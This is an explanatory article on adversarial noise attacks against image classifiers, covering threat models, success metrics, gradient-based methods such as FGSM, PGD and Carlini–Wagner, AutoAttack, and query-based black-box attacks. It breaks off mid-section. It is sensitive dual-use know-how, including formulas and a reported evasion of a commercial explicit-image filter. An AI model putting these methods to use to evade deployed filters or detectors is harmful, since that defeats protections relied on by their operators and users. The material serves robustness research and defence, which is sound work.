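# Adversarial noise attacks on image classifiers and the use of substitute models against systems with restricted access

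## Adversarial images and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of what it shows. An attacker who adds faint, carefully computed noise to the picture can make the classifier return a wrong name, although a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. Researchers call the noise an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. The noise is easiest to compute with the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, but many operators keep these private. Outsiders can then, at most, send in images and read the answers. An attacker in this position must either work out the noise from those answers or compute it on a different model, called a substitute, and try the altered picture on the real one, called the target model.

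### From pixels to a class

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function f that turns this list, x, into one score for each class. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes in its standard version, so a network for ImageNet produces 1,000 scores. A last step rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

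Training sets a model's weights using the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on a given image. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, y. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 57.7% has a loss of 0.55, and one that gives it 0.7% has a loss of almost 5. The gradient of the loss is a list of how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each number in the calculation went up a little. A developer uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss goes down, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to adjust the image so that the loss goes up.

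Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, x′ is the altered image, ‖x′ − x‖ is its distance from the original, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance allowed. Every value in x′ must also stay between 0 and 1 so that it remains a valid image. The attack succeeds if the model classified x correctly and assigns x′ to any other class. The attacker uses the loss as a stand-in for a change of class because the loss increases gradually, which gives the search a direction, whereas the predicted class changes abruptly.

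Most papers measure the noise with one of two distances. The maximum-change distance, written L∞, is the largest change to any single value in the image. The Euclidean distance, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an image had only three values and the noise changed them by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, the maximum-change distance would be 0.02 and the Euclidean distance would be 0.03.

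A common budget is a maximum change of 8/255, which lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget does not limit how many values change, and attacks typically change nearly all of them. On a 224-by-224 image, these changes can add up to a Euclidean distance of about 12. Turning one black pixel white is a Euclidean distance of only 1.7, but the budget forbids it because each of the pixel's colour values changes by more than thirty times the limit.

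Neither distance directly measures whether a person would notice the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which defines both and a third that counts the altered values, acknowledges that none of them matches human perception perfectly. Researchers still use them because they are easy to compute and other published results use them. Budgets still differ between studies. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) allowed 8/255 in their tests on programs that spot AI-manipulated faces, while Wang and colleagues allowed 16/255. A success rate therefore means little without the budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends, among other checks, confirming that the success rate rises as the budget grows. If it does not, something is wrong with the test.

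### The discovery

Attempts to evade classifiers predate deep learning. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. Those filters were linear, meaning that they added up weighted evidence, so spammers could change the sum by inserting innocent words. In 2013, groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently used gradients to show that more complicated models could also be fooled, though many researchers had hoped for some years that such models would be more resistant. Biggio's group attacked classifiers that sort inputs into malicious and benign, including small neural networks. Szegedy's group attacked deep networks for image classification and coined the term "adversarial example".

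Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem the other way round from the formula above, fixing the wrong class they wanted and searching for the noise of smallest Euclidean length that would produce it. On ImageNet, the noise they needed was too faint to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, credits them with the first empirical observation of the effect.

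They also found that the same altered image often misled classifiers that differed in architecture or had learned from different parts of the training data, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) summarized a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. This was surprising because two networks trained for the same task start from different random weights and may have different numbers of layers, so noise fitted tightly to one ought to be useless against the other. The effect is called transferability, and without it a substitute model would be of no use to an attacker.

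The 2014 paper also contains the example that most introductions have reproduced since. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then used the one-step fast gradient sign method to shift each of the image's values by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's numerical scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the noise alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the noise was not a faint picture of a gibbon.

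A budget that suits one kind of image may be far too large for another. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same paper used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full range of pixel values, which would ruin a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because each pixel of a digit amounts to "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily.

In the panda example, the noise only pushed the image away from "panda", and the attacker did not choose "gibbon" as the result. An attack that accepts any wrong answer is untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns one particular wrong answer, the intended class, t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a different formula for this case, in which the attacker minimises L(f(x′), t), the loss measured against the intended class, within the same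 budget. With 1,000 classes, any of 999 answers will do for an untargeted attack, but only one will do for a targeted attack. Targeted attacks are therefore harder, and researchers allow them more rounds of adjustment. Wang and colleagues, following common practice, allowed 300 rounds for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones. The distinction disappears when a model has only two classes. The deepfake detectors that Mamede and colleagues tested classify images as "manipulated" or "authentic", so an attacker with a manipulated image has only one wrong answer to aim for.

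### What the attacker can see

Most of the disagreement about how dangerous such attacks are stems from different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In the strongest case, white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data and the details of the training procedure. Few real attackers know this much, and NIST says the main reason to study this case is to test defences against the worst possible adversary. A defence that survives this test should also stop weaker attackers.

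Black-box access means any access that doesn't include the model's weights, and the term covers very different situations. With score access, each query (an image the attacker submits) returns a probability or score for every class. The attacker can alter a few pixels, see whether the score for the correct class has dropped, and adjust. With label-only access, the model returns only its chosen class, so most small alterations produce no visible change in the output. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of a face-recognition tool that reports only whether two faces match.

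Many commercial services fall between these two cases, returning scores for only a few of the most likely classes. Research has rarely studied this setting, and Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed explicitly for it. They built a better one, but even with 100,000 queries and the score of the top class, it usually performed worse than an existing attack that uses only labels. More information should never hurt an attacker, so the result reflects how little work had gone into this setting. It also shows that, among today's attacks, those that use more information don't always perform better.

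At the lowest level of access, the attacker cannot query the target and must send one finished image without testing it on the target first. Malware authors are often in this position because they cannot see the output of the victim's filter. The remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the noise on a substitute model and uses it against the target.

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights may still be able to query it without limit. Suya and colleagues describe such a case, in which the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, a sealed part of the processor. The operator of an online service may also hide the weights, but charge for each query, cap the number per day, or become suspicious of a customer who sends ten thousand nearly identical pictures.

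An attacker who cannot query the target may still know a good deal about it. Training a substitute on the same photographs as the target, with the same list of classes, gives the attacker a large advantage. Suya and colleagues found this to be the most studied setting of all. They found no attacks designed for someone who has plenty of data that resembles the target's only partly or not at all. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect pictures from the internet but hardly anyone can sample from a company's private training set.

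*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) makes the same criticism more strongly. It argues that a transfer attack should in principle use no prior knowledge of the target, that much of the literature breaks this rule, and that shared training data and the number of classes both affect how well the noise works. NIST calls attacks with partial knowledge gray-box. Its typical assumptions for them include access to data distributed like the training data, so many experiments labeled black-box are gray-box by NIST's standard.

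### Counting successes

Researchers report the attack success rate for nearly every experiment. This is the share of altered images on which the target model gives the answer the attacker wants, but researchers do not all count the same images. Wang and colleagues divide by all the altered images and count every wrong answer. Mamede and colleagues divide only by the images that the target classified correctly before alteration, so that they do not count the model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

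Suppose an attacker adds noise to the same 100 images and sends them to two target models. Each model then misclassifies half of the images it had classified correctly, and it still misclassifies those it had already got wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Right before, wrong after | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong after the attack, in total | 55 | 70 |
| Success rate over all images | 55% | 70% |
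| Success rate over images first classified correctly | 50% | 50% |

Model B misclassifies 40% of images even without added noise, so counting an attack's success over all images makes the model look much easier to fool. The choice of which images to count matters less for targeted attacks, because an ordinary mistake seldom lands on the intended class.

Some published success rates probably count images that the model would have misclassified without an attack. Across the attacks that Wang and colleagues group as gradient-based, success rates ranged from 36.5% to 95.3% against VGG-16, an ordinary network, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% against a model hardened by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. If the hardened model misclassified many of the originals, that would explain why success rates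 had a floor near 40% that hardly depended on the attack. This is why *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks researchers to report accuracy without any attack as well. Another remedy is to discard misclassified originals before computing any noise, as *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) did in a comparison of 18 classifiers.

Work on defences often reports the opposite quantity, robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for defended models, defines it as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Nobody can test every perturbation, so a test with any one attack gives only an upper limit. If model A above still classifies 45 of the 100 images correctly under an attack, its robust accuracy is at most 45%, and a stronger attack may lower that limit.

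For transfer attacks, the denominator can also be the number of images that fool the substitute. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports the share of these images that also fool the target, alongside other measures. If the noise had fooled the substitute on 60 of the 100 images, and 48 of those had also fooled model A, this rate would be 80%, compared with the 55% and 50% in the table for the same experiment.

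## Computing the noise from a model's gradients

An attacker who has a model's weights can often find effective noise with a single gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues used the simplest kind of classifier, a weighted sum, to explain why. Their argument led them to the fast gradient sign method, which most later white-box attacks build on.

### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each value of the image by a weight and adds up the products. The total, w·x, is its score, and the class depends on whether the score is positive or negative. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may move each value by at most ε. The best move is to raise a value by ε if its weight is positive and lower it by ε if its weight is negative. This noise is ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

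ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 8/255, each value contributes only about 0.00003, but together they move the score by about 4.7. That could raise a score from −2.35 to +2.35, which, under the usual conversion to probabilities, lowers the probability of the correct class from 91% to 9%.

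Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.012, which changes the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. The aligned noise moves the score √n times as far, which is 388 times here. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the ratio is only 28.

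Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those altered with a budget of 0.25.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like one. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and η is a small change to the image, then

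L(f(x + η), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g·η

The gradient takes the place of the weights, so the noise that raises this estimate the most is ε·sign(g). This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The attacker runs the image through the network once, then works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker multiplies the signs of the gradient by ε, adds the result to the image, and limits the new pixel values to between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the intended class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Using only the signs is best only under a maximum-change budget, which allows every value to move by the full ε. Under a Euclidean budget, the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length.

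Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to work on deep networks because developers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The most common part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With a budget of 0.25, the method fooled one of their deep networks on 89.4% of handwritten digits, and the network was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. An RBF network, which is strongly nonlinear, misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%.

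A single step is a crude attack, however, because it relies on slopes measured at the starting point, which may be wrong further out. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A budget of 2/255 halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3, but raising the budget to 32/255 hardly lowered it further. Accuracy fell almost to zero only near 128/255, where people could no longer recognise the images either.

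### How far linearity explains the effect

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument accounts only for the shift in the score and not for the score itself, which can also grow with the number of pixels. In the worked example above, if all 150,528 weights were positive, an image with an average value of 0.5 would score about 75, and a shift of 4.7 would be minor. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the image, the score would typically be about 0.2 in magnitude, and the same shift would be far larger than the score. The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't determine whether a classifier is vulnerable.

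To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The noise needed to fool the classifiers was equally visible at both sizes. This test is narrow because the extra pixels mostly repeated their neighbours. Their second example is stronger evidence. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which anyone can see. A budget of 8/255 allows only about a sixteenth of that change, so linear behaviour is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

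They also point out that the noise that fools a linear classifier on digits is visible and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the noise that fools GoogLeNet on photographs is invisible and resembles nothing recognisable. They suggest that such noise works because the boundary between two classes can tilt until it runs very close to the data. The tilt occurs along directions in which the training images hardly vary, so it barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

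The original argument still partly holds despite the first objection. Developers usually give a unit with n inputs starting weights proportional to 1/√n, which keeps its score about the same size as n grows. The sum of the weights' absolute values still grows as √n, and so does the shift in the score that an attacker can cause. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the corresponding sum of gradient sizes also grows as √n in many standard architectures before training. In its experiments, average gradient size also correlated closely with vulnerability.

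Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions and changes slope at their borders. They computed every border on the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version. There would be none if the linear account were literally true, but they found many. On handwritten digits, the line typically crossed 1.36 times as many regions as a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradients along this line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attack, the line crossed up to five times fewer regions, so these networks were more linear than ordinary ones, although the theory attributes vulnerability to too much linearity.

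Other measurements favour the linear account. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the score of the intended class rose almost linearly along the line from an original image to an altered one, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings may be compatible, because most of the 150,528 components of a photograph's gradient can change while the slope along one line stays fairly steady. The networks and attacks also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

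Researchers still use the fast gradient sign method to gauge how linear a model is. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on altering training images so that models learn little from them, treats a larger loss of accuracy under the attack as a sign of a more linear model. Sotoudeh and Thakur's robust networks show a weakness in this measure, because a nearly linear network can still resist the attack if its gradients are small.

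Theorists have proved a version of the effect for networks with random weights. According to *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), one gradient step of about 1/√n times the image's length is enough to change a two-layer network's answer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to more layers. It notes that high-dimensional geometry can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why such a simple method finds them. These proofs show that networks can have this weakness without training, but trained networks may fail for a different reason.

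In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They suspect superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons and interfere with each other. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that making a network more robust does not always reduce superposition, which is evidence against the simple form of the idea.

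*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that the set of images a network classifies as a given concept extends in far too many directions. It also rejects the older idea that networks fail only on images unlike natural ones, because earlier researchers had found adversarial examples among natural-looking images.

Linearity explains how tiny changes can add up, but not which classifiers are vulnerable or why the noise looks as it does. An attacker doesn't need a complete explanation, because the method works whenever enough of the gradient's signs stay correct over a distance of ε. If too few do, the attacker can recompute them along the way.

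### Taking many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues did this by repeating the fast gradient sign method with a small step size, α:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(f(xₖ), y)))

The iterated method starts from the original image and computes a new gradient at each step. The clip function limits each value's change from the original to the budget ε and keeps all values within the valid range. With a step size α of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255, the rule for setting the number of steps gave 10. The iterated method produced stronger attacks than the single step at all budgets below 48/255, with finer noise that left the pictures recognisable.

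An untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces a dull mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" therefore introduced a targeted version that aims for the class the model considers least likely, which can make the model label a dog as an aeroplane.

The extra steps help against the model that supplies the gradients but can reduce success against others. Wang and colleagues computed noise on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and sent the same altered images to other models. One step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, and ten steps fooled it on 99.6%. Against VGG-16, however, the success rate fell from 54.6% with one step to 36.5% with ten. Against a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, it fell from 11.9% to 7.5%. The usual explanation is that repeated steps exploit details of the loss that are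 peculiar to one network. The drop in transfer matters to an attacker who relies on a substitute model, but not to one with white-box access to the target. Later methods use momentum and other changes to recover the lost transfer.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues treated the iterated method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to optimise a quantity within fixed limits. They also started from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. With a budget of 8/255, a random start might move a red value of 120 to 115, and steps of 2 would then raise it to 117, 119 and so on while the gradient stays positive. The value turns back if the gradient changes sign and stops if it reaches the edge of the budget. The attacker can repeat the run from other starting points and keep any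 result that fools the model.

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached very similar losses from different random starts, even though the loss has many separate peaks and a search could easily stop at a poor one. They ran it from 100,000 starts on each of five images, and the runs ended at points far apart. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better noise than PGD, though they acknowledged that a few isolated higher peaks might exist.

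"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also reports attacks on a model hardened by adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 8/255, the model's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with one step alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points. For a similarly hardened model of handwritten digits, increasing the attack from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs of 100 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

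### Searching for the smallest change

The gradient sign methods and PGD fix a budget and raise the loss as far as they can within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead returns to the approach of Szegedy's group and looks for the smallest noise, δ, that produces the intended class, t. In its Euclidean version, the attacker minimises

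‖δ‖² + c·h(x + δ)

where

h(x′) = max(largest score of any other class − score of t, −κ)

The first term keeps the noise small, and the second falls as the score of class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. The scores in h are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. When κ is zero, h stops falling once t's score equals the highest other score. A larger κ requires t's score to exceed that score by a margin, which also makes the altered image more likely to fool other models.

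The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search barely changes the original image, and if it is too large, the search changes the class quickly but uses more noise than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c that worked. To compare different versions of h, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value. This took 200,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method.

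They kept the pixel values valid with a change of variable. They set each altered value to ½(tanh(v) + 1) and adjusted v instead of δ. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the altered value always lies between 0 and 1, and the search needs no clipping. Rounding to the whole colour steps of an image file can undo such small noise. When it did, they repaired the image by adjusting one value at a time.

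Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on 1,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. Each attack could use as much noise as it needed to reach a randomly chosen class. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, succeeded on 2% of images. The iterated method succeeded on 99%, with an average maximum change of 0.01. The maximum-change version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all of them, with an average of 0.006, or about one and a half of the 255 colour steps. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success, all three methods succeeded on every image with an average change of 0.004.

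Using raw scores also overcame defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the raw scores about a hundred times larger, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to zero. This effect, called gradient masking, made the attacker's gradients useless without making the network any harder to fool. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image because differences between raw scores still had usable gradients.

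### AutoAttack as a standard test

A developer who tests a new defence with a badly tuned attack will conclude that it works. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common causes of such mistakes in PGD tests. One is the fixed step size, and the other is the usual loss, whose gradient vanishes when the model is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

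- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss.** It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
- **Auto-PGD with a new loss.** The new loss divides the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 9, 6 and 1, the ratio is 3/8, and it stays 3/8 if the model multiplies all its scores by 100. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss against each of nine likely wrong classes.
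- **FAB.** Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, it searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- **Square Attack.** It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and only the model's scores, with no gradients at all.

The choice of loss made more difference than the step size. Across 43 models, Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by an average of one or two percentage points compared with the best ordinary version of PGD, while the new loss lowered it by four or five.

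Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Three CIFAR-10 models, attacked with budgets of about 8/255, show why AutoAttack needs several attacks. The first comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the other two are later defences by groups led by Matan Atzmon and Chang Xiao.

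| Accuracy | Mądry's model | Atzmon's model | Xiao's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.1% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 44.8% | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 44.3% | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| AutoAttack, all four | 44.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% |
| Originally reported under attack | 47.0% | 43.2% | 52.4% |

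On Mądry's model, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same results, as his group conjectured, and Square Attack does worse. On Atzmon's model, attacks using the usual loss barely work because the model's scores are so large that nearly all the gradients round to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't change the model's answers but makes ordinary PGD far more effective. On Xiao's model, FAB never fools the model, and Square Attack, which doesn't compute gradients, is the most successful. When a gradient-free attack beats all the others, the gradients are probably misleading and the model is weaker than it appears under gradient-based attacks.

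Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and an attack designed for a particular defence may still do better. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench's public leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models by then and listed the best known result for each beside the AutoAttack result.

The older methods are still used in 2026, though for different purposes. Wang and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method and its iterated form as baselines for transfer attacks. The single-step method is too weak to show that a defence works. PGD is still common enough as a robustness test that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies PGD evaluation. The Carlini–Wagner attack's loss, a difference between scores, has had a lasting influence. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with it, and AutoAttack's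 new loss is a rescaled version of it.

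## Attacking through queries when the weights are withheld

An attacker without the weights cannot calculate the gradient directly and has to use queries instead. The attacker can estimate the gradient if the system returns scores, and can still find where the predicted label changes if it returns only labels. Researchers judge these attacks largely by how many queries they take.

### Measuring the gradient from scores

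Let F(x) be a quantity that the attacker can compute from the scores, such as the loss. Raising the i-th value of the image by a small amount δ, and then lowering it by the same amount, gives two results:

F(x + δeᵢ) ≈ F(x) + δ·gᵢ + ½δ²·hᵢ

F(x − δeᵢ) ≈ F(x) − δ·gᵢ + ½δ²·hᵢ

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, gᵢ is the slope the attacker wants to know, and hᵢ is the curvature. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels both F(x) and the curvature, which leaves

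gᵢ ≈ [F(x + δeᵢ) − F(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

If the loss is 0.5502 with a pixel's red value one colour step higher and 0.5498 with it one step lower, the finite-difference estimate of the slope is 0.0004 divided by 2/255, or about 0.05.

The attacker has to repeat this for every value in the image. For a 224-by-224 colour image, one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and a ten-step attack takes more than three million. Comparing each altered image with the original instead would halve the count, but the estimate would be less accurate because the error from curvature would no longer cancel.

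*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. For F it used the gap between the raw scores of the two most likely classes, much as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. The model returned only probabilities, but the attacker can compute this gap by subtracting the logarithm of one probability from the other, because each logarithm equals the raw score minus a constant that is the same for every class.

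With noise limited to 8/255, a ten-step attack using estimated gradients fooled a 32-layer ResNet on every image. An attack using the model's weights also fooled it every time, with noise of almost the same average length. Estimating the gradients therefore barely weakened the attack, but it required 61,440 queries per image.

### Fewer queries per gradient

The fast gradient sign method works if enough of the signs are correct, so an attacker can use a much rougher estimate of the gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues divided the 3,072 values at random into groups of eight and moved all the values in a group together. Two queries give the average slope of the group, and all eight values receive the same sign. If the slopes within a group are unrelated, the step achieves about 1/√8, or 35%, of the rise that exact signs would produce, with an eighth of the queries.

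| Untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One step, every value measured | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 768 | 66.8% |
| Ten steps, every value measured | 61,440 | 100% |
| Ten steps, groups of eight | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Grouping lowers the success rate of a single-step attack by about 19 percentage points, but over ten steps the errors largely average out because each step draws new groups. The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the 400 directions in which natural images vary most, and measured slopes only along those. This method requires images resembling the training data, and it succeeded in 81% of ten-step targeted attacks, compared with 97% for random groups. The researchers also tried random grouping on Clarifai's commercial filter for explicit images, and changed its answer for 20 of the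 21 images they had chosen, using about 200 queries per image.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, moved all the values at once, in random directions. Their method, natural evolution strategies, draws n lists of random numbers, u₁ to uₙ, from a normal distribution and computes

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

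where σ sets the size of the trial changes. For small σ, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times g·uᵢ, the slope along that direction. Directions that lead uphill get a positive weight and directions that lead downhill a negative one. The random components cancel on average and the true gradient remains.

With few directions, however, little of the noise cancels. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 directions, for each estimate on images with 268,203 values. That many random directions capture only about 1% of the gradient's length, and the rest of the estimate is noise. The attack still works because random noise hardly affects the score, as the linear argument in the previous section showed, while the small aligned part moves the image in the right direction at every step. The attack needed a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps, to make Inception v3 return a randomly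 chosen wrong class. Measuring a single gradient value by value would have taken 536,406 queries.

Bhagoji and colleagues found an equivalent method less reliable than their own grouping method. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the model on 88% of images, while grouping reached 99% with about as many queries. It was also sensitive to the choice of σ and step size.

### Random search with squares

The Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, searches for the noise directly. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) observed in *Square Attack* that when each value may change by at most ε, successful noise usually moves nearly every value by the full ε. The attacker therefore only has to choose whether each value goes up or down, and can do so by trial and error.

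The search starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign for each colour. The attacker then picks a square at a random position, gives each colour in it a new random sign, and sends the resulting image to the model. The attacker keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, and otherwise discards it. Each attempt uses one query. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-by-224 image, and they get smaller as the search goes on.

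Squares work well because convolutional networks apply small square filters to an image. A uniform patch affects a filter most when it covers the whole area the filter reads. A 6-by-6-pixel patch contains 16 complete positions of a 3-by-3 filter, while a 3-by-12 patch of the same area contains only 10. In tests on ResNet-50, squares needed an average of 73 queries, compared with 93 for rectangles and 401 for the same number of scattered pixels, each changed with its own sign.

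Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image the network had originally classified correctly, using a median of 11 queries. Against Inception v3, it failed on 0.3% of images and used a median of 24 queries and an average of 197. Against VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

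These medians come from convolutional networks and may not hold for other designs. In *Contract And Conquer*, a paper on an attack that trains a substitute, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) reran the Square Attack on 100 ImageNet images with 500 queries and a very large perturbation budget of 0.25. It succeeded on 98% of images against ResNet-50 but only 26% against ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. Even if the attack's squares suit filters, the architecture cannot be the whole reason for this gap, because the attack did about equally well against both designs on CIFAR-10.

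### Following the boundary with labels only

The finite-difference method fails when the model returns only labels, because both queries almost always return the same label, making the estimated slope zero. Small changes to an image can change its label only near the decision boundary, the surface that separates images the model classifies correctly from images it gets wrong.

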